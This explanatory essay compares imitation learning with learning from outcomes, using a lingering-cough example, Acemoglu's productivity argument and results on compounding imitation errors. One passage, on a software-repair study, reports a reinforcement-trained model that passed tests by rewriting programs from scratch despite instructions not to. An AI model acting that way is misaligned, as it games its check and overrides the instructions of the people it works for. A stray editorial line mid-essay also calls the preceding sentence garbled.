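# Learning from human behaviour and learning from outcomes: how far imitation takes AI in judgement-heavy work

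## What is the difference between learning from behaviour and learning from outcomes?

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write out its rules by hand. When a model is meant to make decisions, the examples can record what people did, such as the treatment a doctor chose or the applicant a manager hired. They can also record how things turned out, such as whether the patient got better or the new employee did the job well. A model fitted to people's choices learns to choose roughly as they do, while one fitted to results can, at least in principle, learn to choose better, because it isn't trained to copy them.

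The distinction matters most in work where results go unrecorded, as is common in professional work. A doctor's notes normally record what the doctor prescribed, but often not whether it helped, since patients who recover rarely come back to report it. A model trained on those notes therefore learns mainly from the doctors' decisions.

### Contexts, actions and outcomes

Suppose a doctor sees a 54-year-old woman who has been coughing for nine weeks. She has never smoked, her lungs are clear on examination, and she takes a blood-pressure drug of a type that gives some people a dry cough. These facts are the *context*, meaning whatever the decision-maker knows when deciding. The doctor can prescribe an inhaler in case she has asthma, switch the blood-pressure drug, or wait. The doctor's choice is the *action*. The *outcome* is what happens afterwards, such as whether the cough has gone eight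 weeks later.

Murphy (2024) illustrates the standard set-up with clinical trials in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field. The current patient's features are the context, the treatment is the action, and the reward is a numerical score for the result. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on the context, and doctors have policies too, though mostly unwritten ones.

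Let *x* be the context, *a* the action and *y* the outcome. A record of behaviour is a list of pairs (*x*, *a*), and a record that includes outcomes is a list of triples (*x*, *a*, *y*). Suppose 1,000 patients share the context above and their doctors acted as follows (the figures are invented).

| Action | Share of doctors who chose it | Cough gone after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an inhaler | 60% | 40% |
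| Switch the blood-pressure drug | 30% | 70% |
| Wait | 10% | 35% |

Someone with only the pairs can work out just the middle column. The triples also supply the right-hand column, but only for the action the doctor actually took, and keeping more records would not change that. If a patient got the inhaler, nobody knows what switching her drug would have done.

### Imitation, prediction of outcomes and reinforcement learning

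*Imitation*, which engineers also call behaviour cloning, means training a model to predict what people did in a situation and then using its predictions as decisions. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), a paper on learning from fixed records, traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1988. It gives the objective as choosing the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log π(*a* | *x*) over the pairs. A model fitted to the table learns the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%. It can then draw its decisions in those proportions or always choose the most common one, the inhaler. The objective does not penalise the model for choosing the inhaler, even though it failed most of the patients who got it. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found the same gap between predicting human actions and doing the task well when they trained robot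 arms to copy human operators. The saved version of the model that best predicted held-out human actions performed 50 to 100% worse than the version that was best at the task.

*Prediction of outcomes* uses the triples to estimate *y* from *x* and *a*, such as how likely this patient is to stop coughing if she gets the inhaler, and how likely if she changes drug. A person or a program then compares the estimates and takes the action with the highest one. In the table, that action is switching the drug, which most of the doctors did not do. But the estimates can mislead if the patients who got each treatment differed in ways the record doesn't show. Suppose the doctors switched the drug mainly for patients who mentioned that the cough began soon after the new pills, and nobody recorded that remark. Then 70% overstates how well switching would work for everyone else.

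*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score higher. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) defines the aim as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In the same paper, the data set for behaviour cloning contains only situations paired with the actions that an expert or a human annotator supplied, with no rewards. A model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own actions, so it can find a good one that no person in the record ever took. It also has to try bad ones, which does little harm in a board game but is unacceptable in surgery, except under the safeguards of a clinical trial. Offline reinforcement learning avoids these experiments by using a fixed record of past actions and their rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning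 Over Behavioral Cloning?*, describe it as widely understood that this variant can extract a good policy even from poor decisions, whereas imitation does not improve on whoever made them.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of learning on the same task, repairing faulty software. The experiment used about 22,000 faulty programs, each with a fix written by a human programmer and a set of tests that a correct program must pass. Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model to imitate the human fixes. It learned to make small, local edits like a programmer's, but the edited programs often still failed the tests. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing the tests. It passed far more often, but did so by rewriting programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Their explanation, which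 seems right to me, is that the size of an edit is visible in every human example, whereas its correctness is only implicit.

The last sentence above was garbled. It should read: "Damani and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the size of an edit is visible in every example, but its correctness is only implicit."

### Ratings are opinions about actions

Much of the training of current AI systems uses people's judgements of actions, which are neither behaviour nor outcomes. Suppose a senior physician reads two plans for the coughing patient and marks the one she prefers. The record has a context, an action and a score, so it looks like a triple. But the score is her judgement of the action, made before anyone knows the result, and if she shares the common belief in inhalers she will prefer the inhaler.

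A rating can cover plans that no doctor in the record proposed, and it separates better plans from worse ones, whereas imitation treats every recorded action as an example to follow. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, and the predicted preference becomes the reward. The reward is therefore still based on people's opinions, even though the algorithm is reinforcement learning.

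A model can score answers in place of a person. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the makers of OLMo 2, an open language model, built their preference data. They collected answers from 20 other models and from early versions of their own. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. They labelled the answer with the highest average score as preferred and a random pick from the rest as rejected.

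### Where a language model gets each signal

A language model learns to continue text, and its training mixes all of these signals in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of an open model. The larger model starts with pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), drawn largely from web pages and academic documents. This is imitation, because the model learns to predict what the writer put next. The text includes some outcomes, such as clinical trial results and online complaints about pills that caused a cough, but the model is still learning to predict what people wrote about them.

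The model next learns to imitate example answers, including machine-written ones with long passages of reasoning. It then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, which push it towards the better one. The last stage is reinforcement learning, largely with *verifiable rewards*, meaning scores from an automatic check such as a software test or a comparison with a known answer. The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter model at these later stages.

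| Test | After example answers | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning | After more of the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by an AI judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

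Training on the preference pairs raised the chat score by more than nine points. The later training erased that entire gain but improved mathematics and precise instruction following. General knowledge hardly changed. Because the stages ran in a fixed order, the table doesn't show what each signal would do alone, but the gains from automatic checks were mostly on tasks where answers are easy to check.

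Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists its training data as public internet text, public and private data sets, and synthetic data from other models. It also describes further training to shape the model's behaviour and mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers. For the coughing patient, a language model may therefore draw on what doctors wrote, example answers and people's ratings. Checking automatically whether she recovered would require a follow-up record, which most of these sources don't have.

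### What makes a task judgement-heavy

A task is *judgement-heavy* when good action depends on a lot of context and success is hard to observe or define. Weather forecasting requires a lot of context, but it isn't judgement-heavy because the next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) makes a similar distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks.

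The right treatment for a cough depends on the patient's history, her other drugs and how she describes the problem. Success is hard to observe because many coughs clear up by themselves, so recovery is weak evidence that the treatment worked. A missed serious illness may also be found only years later, by another doctor.

Hiring is another clear case, though more of the difficulty is in defining a good outcome. A good hire might be someone who stays, sells a lot, or makes colleagues better at their jobs, and these definitions can favour different applicants. An employer who settles on one measurable quantity, such as length of stay, has chosen a *proxy*, a stand-in for the outcome that matters. The employer also has no record of how rejected applicants would have done.

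Fixing a software bug is a borderline case of judgement-heavy work. Tests show quickly and fairly objectively whether the program works, but Damani and colleagues point out that a fix can pass every test and still be of little value to a programmer who no longer recognises the code. How we classify the task depends on whether the employer wants a program that runs today or one that colleagues can maintain for years.

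### Average practitioner, best practitioner, best possible decision

A claim that an AI "matches experts" can refer to any of three standards, and these can differ widely, as the invented figures for the cough illustrate.

The *average practitioner* is all the doctors taken together. Weighting each action's recovery rate by the share of doctors who chose it gives an average of 48.5%. A model that copies the doctors' choices in the same proportions also gets 48.5%. A model that always picks the most common choice gets 40%, which is worse than the doctors' average because the majority is wrong in this case.

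The *best practitioner* is the individual with the best results. A doctor who switched the drug for nine patients in ten and gave the rest an inhaler would reach 67%. A model could aim at this standard by copying only her, but someone would first have to identify her. The Stanford AI Lab team could sort its six robot operators into "worse", "okay" and "better", in a task where anyone can see whether the block left the table. In medicine, people often have to judge doctors by seniority or reputation, because identifying the best doctor for coughs requires the outcome data that is missing.

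The *best possible decision* is the action with the highest expected outcome given what the decision-maker could know at the time. Of the three recorded actions, switching the drug is best, at 70%. Murphy calls the shortfall from the optimum *regret*, which here is 21.5 percentage points for the average doctor and 3 for the best one. The true optimum may be higher, because a treatment that none of these doctors tried might work better. Even if a doctor always switched the drug, three in ten patients would still be coughing after eight weeks, so one bad result is weak evidence of a bad decision.

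## What is Acemoglu's argument that AI will only match humans at hard tasks?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, expects AI to end up close to the average practitioner in judgement-heavy work, such as diagnosing a lingering cough. He argues this in a few pages of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper about economic growth first circulated in 2024. To forecast how much AI would raise productivity over ten years, he needed a view on which kinds of work AI learns well. He estimated a total gain of at most 0.66% if AI does as well everywhere as it did in early experiments, and at most 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder to learn.

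### The argument, premise by premise

Acemoglu defines an *easy-to-learn* task as one where people can reliably observe the outcome and the link between action and outcome is simple. Boiling an egg is an example, because anyone can see whether the egg is too soft, and the result depends mostly on the cooking time. Other examples are checking the identity of someone locked out of a computer system and writing a well-known programming routine. A model can learn these tasks from the results or by copying people, and its developers can use the results to find out who is worth copying.

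For hard-to-learn tasks the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. What works depends heavily on context. Many past events may interact to cause a cough, and the doctor has to keep many rare conditions in mind.
2. There is no clear measure of success. Nobody has a large, carefully checked data set of successful diagnoses and cures.
3. Most of the training data will therefore record how people acted in similar cases.
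4. Without a measure of success, developers will struggle to tell which people are best, so they can't copy only those people.
5. The model will tend to perform about as well as the average human decision-maker.
6. Because it has learned what people already do, it will offer workers few insights they lack, and so it will do little to make them more productive.

Acemoglu states this mathematically in a footnote. An unknown function *f* turns an action and a context into an outcome. With enough records of all three, a model can learn *f*, or a simplified version of it, and look for the action that gives the best outcome. If the outcomes are missing, the model can only learn what he calls *G*, which lists the actions people take in each context. He does not prove that a model trained this way can't outperform the people it imitates.

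Acemoglu states the conclusion more strongly in the main text than in the footnote, where his version is easier to defend. He writes in the main text that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance", but in the footnote he says only that it is "less likely" to do better than humans, and that it can sometimes reach expert level if someone can identify the experts.

The model faces two separate limits. It stays near the average because nobody knows whom to copy, and even copying the best person would keep it within the human range. If a hospital could identify its best doctor for coughs, a model trained only on her decisions would beat the average doctor but still repeat her mistakes.

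### "Easy" does not mean easy for people

Acemoglu points out that AI saves the most money on tasks that are easy for a machine to learn but difficult and expensive for people. People may find some tasks fairly straightforward even though they are hard for a machine to learn. He has in mind tasks that rely on intuition, experience and judgement, which people do not learn just by watching others. A trainee doctor also examines patients, asks colleagues why they chose a treatment and hears about her own mistakes, whereas a model trained on clinical notes has only the notes to learn from.

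Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks differs from the one economists have long made between routine and non-routine tasks. Routine tasks repeat the same activity in a predictable setting, as in knitting or operating a telephone switchboard, so a programmer can write out the steps. Composing a simple text is not routine in that sense, but it is easy to learn.

Acemoglu accepts that AI can surpass everyone at easy-to-learn tasks. Suppose people usually put eggs in cold water and then heat it, but eggs turn out more consistently if they go in once the water boils. A model with access to the results might discover this, even if no cook in its data had tried it. Acemoglu treats AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, as another example, because it found effective chess moves that human players had not known. Chess is far more complicated than boiling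 an egg, but the result of a game is clear.

Predicting the shapes of proteins, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, only partly fits the definition. The link between action and outcome is extremely complex, which makes the problem hard. But scientists can observe the right answer, so a model with enough computing power could do better than humans, Acemoglu writes, as AlphaFold did.

That concession implies that complexity can't be what holds AI to the human level, because AlphaFold exceeded human performance at a task with no simple link between action and outcome. Complexity makes learning slower and increases the data it needs, but the limit comes from missing data on outcomes. Diagnosing coughs is then hard to learn partly because few clinics check whether their patients recovered, though they could in principle start doing so.

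### How he sorted the tasks

To quantify his argument, Acemoglu had to decide how much of the work that AI affects is hard. He started with 4,089 tasks that an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues had classified as exposed to AI. He sorted them with a procedure that used GPT-4 and built on the tasks' short descriptions in O\*NET, a database of American occupations.

He first classified the verbs by hand. He put *compute*, *count*, *draft*, *grade*, *transcribe* and *write* in the easy group and *diagnose*, *hire*, *advise*, *educate* and *care* in the hard one. He left some, such as *analyse* and *inspect*, as uncertain. He then classified 332 broader categories of work activity, also by hand. He classed maintaining financial records as easy, for example, and monitoring the health of people or animals as hard. A topic model, a statistical method for grouping texts by the words they share,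 picked up further detail from the wording of each task. A trained classifier then sorted the tasks. By this method, at most 73% of the exposed tasks are easy.

The broad pattern is sensible, but many individual choices are debatable. *Grade* is classed as an easy verb, though two teachers can disagree about an essay and nothing that happens later shows who was right. "Evaluate project feasibility" is classed as an easy activity, though it may take years to learn whether a project was feasible. Teaching safety procedures is classed as easy, while *instruct* and *educate* are classed as hard. More importantly, the procedure works from task descriptions, which don't show whether employers keep track of the results. Two hospitals might employ people for the same "diagnose" task, but only one might follow up its patients.

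### The sum

The forecast is for total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which lets him estimate the gain by multiplying the share of GDP that AI affects by the average cost saving in that share.

Eloundou and colleagues' data imply that AI could affect about 20% of American work, weighted by wages. Acemoglu then uses an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of exposed tasks. Their estimate covers only computer vision, and he admits that extending it to all of AI is "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of GDP. He then averages the results of two experiments to estimate that AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5% of total costs in the relevant industries, so the saving is 14.4% of total costs.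 Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives his first estimate of 0.66%.

The refined estimate splits the 4.6% into easy and hard tasks.

| Tasks | Share of GDP affected | Saving in labour costs | Saving in total costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.3% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.48% |
| Hard | 1.3% | 7% | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| Both | 4.6% | | | 0.53% |

The 7% is an assumption. Acemoglu writes that the savings on hard tasks were impossible to know because AI had not yet reached most of them. He based his figure on three experiments with tasks he judged progressively harder. AI made programmers about 56% faster at setting up a standard web server, office workers 40% faster at short writing tasks, and customer-support staff 14% faster. He supposed that many hard tasks are more difficult for AI than simple customer support, so he halved the 14% to get 7%.

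The total depends little on that guess. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would be 0.48%. If it saved as much as on easy tasks, the gain would return to 0.66%, and if it saved twice as much, the gain would be only about 0.85%. The gain is small mainly because AI affects so little of the economy in Acemoglu's forecast. Someone who rejects his argument about copying could therefore still forecast a modest gain, and someone who accepts it could forecast a much larger one by expecting AI to affect more of the economy.

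Average performance also doesn't necessarily mean small savings. In a 2026 interview with Fortune, Acemoglu explained that automation raises productivity only when machines do a task significantly cheaper or better than people. A model that diagnosed coughs only as well as the average doctor could still be far cheaper. To rule out large savings, he needs a further claim, such as that AI takes a long time to learn hard tasks or that a doctor must still check each answer. In the paper, he predicts that AI will learn hard tasks slowly, and in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, he argues that AI is still far from reliable enough to automate whole jobs. But both claims are about the pace of progress, and they could stop being true even if models still learned mainly from people.

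### Published criticisms

Most published criticism concerns the economics rather than the limits of copying. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a 2024 blog post also titled *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, called the method misleading altogether. He was responding to the first draft, which had slightly higher estimates of 0.71% and 0.55%. His main complaint is that the calculation includes savings on existing work but leaves out new products, which he thinks can bring much larger gains. He adds that AI will also raise average productivity by driving the least productive firms out of business, as international trade does.

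Acemoglu says he left out new tasks because they are harder to measure, because he thinks the industry is more interested in automation and online advertising, and because the best uses may require new institutions. Cowen disputes the claim about the industry's interests and points out that none of these reasons shows the gains would be small. Cowen's argument is stronger, at least if the 0.53% is meant to forecast AI's whole effect. The figure is easier to defend as an estimate of savings on existing work.

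Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. Cowen replied that a forecast is misleading if big gains arrive just after it ends. Acemoglu's reasoning allows AI to surpass people on scientific problems where researchers can check the answer, such as protein folding. His total excludes these problems, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do when it learns from outcomes.

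The economists who discussed the paper for the journal were more sympathetic. Cœuré (2024), who worked at France's competition authority, commented on the paper under its working title, *The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI*, and called its approach reasonable and conservative. He also asked what could make the gains even smaller, and worried that a few powerful AI companies might lock in their customers and slow adoption. Hémous (2025) stressed how uncertain such predictions are, since it is unclear how fast AI will spread and how much it will contribute to innovation.

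Acemoglu's result depends more on his inputs than on his formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his paper with one from the same year by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula but reached a very different conclusion because they used different inputs.

### What Acemoglu has said since

Digital Today reported in May 2026 that Acemoglu's view had not changed much in two years. That July, in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* on Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise his estimates. He said he would raise them "a little bit, but not radically". Models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that would let ordinary firms use them had developed slowly. He thought AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might change this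 within two or three years.

Acemoglu told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that economists were using AI mostly to save labour, and that he saw nobody, himself included, using it to generate ideas they could not have had otherwise. This fits his prediction that AI will bring few new insights, though it is one person's impression of one profession. He didn't revisit the argument about copying, because Cowen had asked about the growth forecast.

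Acemoglu's proposed remedy has become more specific. He told Cowen that models for particular fields, trained on high-quality data, are more promising than one model for everything. In the Huxiu essay, he calls for a market in which experts can create and sell such data. This market would supply more expert decisions to copy, but buyers would still need a way to tell which sellers are good, which is the difficulty he identified in 2024.

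Economic data so far do little to settle whether Acemoglu is right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff members Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small and that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Slow adoption could therefore explain the small effect even if AI were excellent at hard tasks.

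Forecasts for the coming years still vary widely. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but consider 4–5% annual growth a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That is still far above anything in Acemoglu's calculation.

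### Which premises can evidence test?

National productivity figures are a poor test of the argument about copying because many other things affect them. The argument's individual premises are easier to check.

The central premise is that a model trained on people's choices performs about as well as the average person it copied. Researchers can test this in tasks with known outcomes by training a model on the choices alone, then using the outcomes to score both the model and the people. If such models regularly beat most of the people they learned from, the premise is wrong as a general rule.

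The claim that developers can't find the best practitioners without outcomes could also be tested. A study could compare doctors' opinions of their colleagues with how those colleagues' patients fared. Even a weak correlation would let developers train AI to imitate doctors who are somewhat better than average.

In hard tasks, AI may have little to learn from except human choices. Whether it does depends partly on what records exist, such as how often clinics and employers follow up their decisions, and partly on training methods. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks might improve a model's judgement in tasks without them, a possibility Acemoglu does not consider in his footnote.

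To test the prediction that AI will add little to what workers already know, researchers would need to compare people working alone with people working with a model. They would also need to check the 7% figure by measuring time and cost in work such as diagnosis and hiring, including time spent checking the model's answers.

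## Why does copying experts tend to stop at their level?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a short proof for an idealised case. A model that reproduces its experts' choices exactly gets the average of their results, so it can't beat the best of them. Real copies can do worse than that average.

### The proof

Suppose two doctors treat patients with a lingering cough, and each patient has one right treatment. Doctor A chooses it 60% of the time and Doctor B 80%. Each patient sees one of them at random, and the notes don't show which. A model that predicts the treatments recorded in the notes as well as possible will give the right treatment an average probability of 70%. If it chooses treatments by sampling from those probabilities, it will be right 70% of the time, which is better than Doctor A but worse than Doctor B. More notes from the same two doctors would not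 change this.

The general version has *k* experts. Let *f*ᵢ(*a* | *x*) be the probability that expert *i* chooses action *a* in context *x*. Since each case goes to a random expert, the share of cases with context *x* in which the record shows action *a* is

*m*(*a* | *x*) = [*f*₁(*a* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*a* | *x*)] / *k*

Imitation training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. This happens when the model gives each action a probability equal to its share of the record, so a perfectly trained imitator reproduces those shares, *m*.

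Now let *r*(*x*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in context *x*. A policy's expected reward in that context is the sum of every action's reward multiplied by its probability. This is linear in the probabilities, which means that averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their rewards:

*R*(*m*) = [*R*(*f*₁) + … + *R*(*f*ₖ)] / *k*

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so at least one expert does as well as the model or better.

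The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and that the model has the same information the experts had. It also assumes that each expert is equally likely to handle any given case. If Doctor B had written three-quarters of the notes, the model would reach 75%. A model can beat every expert if the experts each handle the cases they are best at, or if the model always picks its most probable action instead of drawing at random, as the proof assumes.

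The proof doesn't depend on the task being hard, so it applies to boiling eggs as well as to diagnosis. It also supports both limits in Acemoglu's argument: copying both doctors gives 70%, and copying only Doctor B gives at most 80%.

Even a model that copies a single person can perform well below that person. For *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) recorded five people collecting coins in a virtual field in eight-minute runs. The participants collected about 244 of the 325 coins on average. The researchers trained a separate model on each of 50 recordings, and none of the models matched the humans. After further training with coins as the reward, the models beat the person they had copied in 62% of cases.

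### Small errors compound in long tasks

A doctor who follows a patient for a year makes many decisions, and each one changes the situation she faces next. Suppose a model has learned to copy good doctors and errs on only 1% of decisions about patients like theirs. At the second visit it prescribes the wrong drug, and the patient comes back with side effects that the good doctors' patients rarely had. Those doctors' notes contain little about how to treat such a patient, so the model is more likely to err again.

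Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated a limit on how much worse than the expert a model that copies it can do. Suppose the model errs with probability ε per decision in the situations the expert meets, and each bad decision adds a penalty of at most 1. Over *T* decisions, the extra penalty can then grow as fast as *T*²ε, because one early mistake can spoil every later decision. With ten decisions and a 1% error rate, we would expect 0.1 mistakes if the decisions were unconnected, but the bound on the extra penalty is 1. With 50 decisions, the figures are 0.5 and 25.

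In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model acts, an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and engineers add her answers to the training data and retrain the model. The model's total error then grows only in proportion to *T*, the number of steps in the task, if the expert could recover from the model's mistakes. This is practical in a racing game, but in a clinic, unless simulated patients were good enough, it would mean letting a model mistreat patients so that a doctor could correct it.

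Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic in one important case. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model learns one rule for the whole task instead of a separate rule for each step, the shortfall grows only linearly with *T*. Ordinary copying achieves this without asking the expert any questions. If the expert's choices vary, as doctors' do, quadratic growth is still possible unless mistakes are recoverable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had earlier proved that quadratic growth can persist even when the learner may question the expert. The two results are compatible because the linear bound depends on the model using one rule throughout.

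In the worst case, errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force a robot arm applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system being controlled is stable. Their proof covers models that respond smoothly and predictably to what they observe. In their simulations, models that planned several actions at a time did better.

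Language models that work through long tasks have a similar problem. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair software by copying a larger one. At first, the small model solved 11.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real faults in public software projects. Copying the larger model's successful attempts raised this to 22.9%. In a separate run, the larger model also supplied the action it would take in situations the small model had reached, and the score reached 27.3%. Plain copying therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but unfamiliar situations had also limited the small model.

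How much errors compound depends on the job. They can build up over the many decisions involved in managing a chronic illness, but they have little chance to when the job is close to a single decision, such as whether to hire one applicant.

### The expert knew something the model doesn't

Doctors hear things they don't write in the notes, such as a patient's remark that a cough began soon after starting a new blood-pressure drug. Suppose doctors switch the drug only for the 30% of patients who say this, and switching works for 70% of them. A model trained without these remarks can learn how often doctors switch the drug but not for which patients, so it switches the drug for a random 30%. If switching works for only 20% of the patients who didn't make the remark, the model's switches will succeed 35% of the time, compared with 70% for the doctors'.

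*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a starker example. Drones that film a motorway can record the position and speed of every car but miss the tail lights. In the paper's simplified version, the right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light of the car in front, and the human driver always chooses correctly. To someone who sees only the traffic, the driver appears to take each of two actions half the time. An imitator that copies this pattern perfectly therefore chooses between the two at random, and scores 0.5 where the driver scores 1.

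A model that copies an expert can provably match the expert if, after accounting for everything the model observes, no hidden factor links the expert's choice to the result. For example, a doctor's unrecorded preference for one brand of inhaler is harmless if all the brands work equally well. An unrecorded symptom can cause problems because it may affect both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's outcome.

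A learner that copies an expert can even do worse than one that has never seen the expert. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with four doors. One has a prize of 1 behind it but needs a code, which a player can find by trial and error. Of the other three, one hides a prize of 2 and two carry a penalty of 2. An expert who knows where the big prize is opens that door at once. The copying learner doesn't know where it is and learns only that experts open one of those three doors, so it picks among them at random and loses two-thirds of a point per game on average. A player who ignored the expert and worked out the code would win 1 every time.

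Something similar could happen in a clinic. An experienced doctor who has listened to a patient's chest may see no need for an X-ray. A model that can't listen to the chest probably should order one, but it would learn from her notes not to. Asking her more questions would not help much, because her answers would still depend on what only she can hear. *RAIL* (2026) makes this point about DAgger, which it says reduces the problem of unfamiliar situations but not the mismatch in information.

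### Copying a habit instead of the reason for it

Giving a model more of what the expert saw can make it a worse copy of the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a model that learns to drive from video. The picture includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking very well from the light alone, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that waits for the light never brakes. A model trained on the same video with the dashboard covered has to use the view of the road instead, and it drives well.

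A model that copies experts can rely on something that accompanies their decisions without causing them, a failure called *causal confusion*. Medical notes contain many such details. Suppose a clinic gives patients a peak-flow meter, a device for monitoring asthma, once the doctor has decided on an inhaler. If the notes mention the meter, a model could use it to predict almost perfectly who was prescribed an inhaler. But new patients don't have a meter yet, so the model would rarely prescribe them an inhaler, whatever their symptoms.

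Testing the model on held-out records doesn't reveal the problem, because the misleading clue is in those records too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained one model with the car's recent path as an input and one without. The model with the extra input predicted the recorded driving better, but in the simulator it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot, however. The Stanford robot experiments showed a similar gap between predicting people's actions and doing the task.

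More data of the same kind may not help either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that extra observations can make the copied policy worse. It also describes experiments in which models of people's preferences learned misleading clues, even from many comparisons.

De Haan and colleagues got better results by training a model that could use any subset of its inputs and then finding out which subset worked. They did this either by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the model act and measuring its reward. The second method needs outcome data, but only to choose among candidate policies. Neither method is a general cure. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, unless the expert is questioned throughout, which is expensive. Some researchers attribute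 these failures to unfamiliar situations rather than causal confusion, but the practical danger is the same either way.

### Good and bad experts in one data set

In the example with two doctors, copying a mix of their notes does ten percentage points worse than copying Doctor B alone. The loss can be far larger in long tasks. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Imitating the Imperfect*, using simulated walking and swimming robots. They built six artificial demonstrators by mixing actions from a skilled control program with actions from a poorly trained one, with the skilled program's share ranging from 10% to 90%. They then trained a model to copy all six without indicating which ones were good.

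| Simulated robot | Average reward in the data | Reward of the plain copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,016 | 1,342 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 2,318 |
| Swimmer | 191 | 21 |
| Walker2d | 3,097 | 308 |

The copies earned between a tenth and a third of the average reward in the data. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns separate decisions. A robot that alternates between two ways of walking may fall over even if one of them works perfectly. A treatment plan could suffer in the same way if a model took the first step from one doctor's approach and the second from another's.

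Pan and colleagues found a way to estimate skill from unlabelled behaviour, but it works only under certain assumptions about how people make mistakes. A more ambitious attempt to exceed the experts' level also relies on assumptions.

### Could a model infer the experts' goal and pursue it better?

A doctor who prescribes the wrong treatment is usually still trying to cure the patient. If a model could infer that goal from her decisions, it might find better ways of reaching it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this idea by inferring a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then training the model on that reward. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the usual method turns a fairly easy copying problem into a hard reinforcement learning problem that the computer must solve repeatedly.

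To infer the goal, the method must assume something about how well people pursue it. The simplest assumption is that they always choose the best action. A common alternative, *noisy rationality*, is that they make mistakes but are more likely to choose actions that serve their goal better.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what remains possible without such assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which captures what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is *p*(*R*). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

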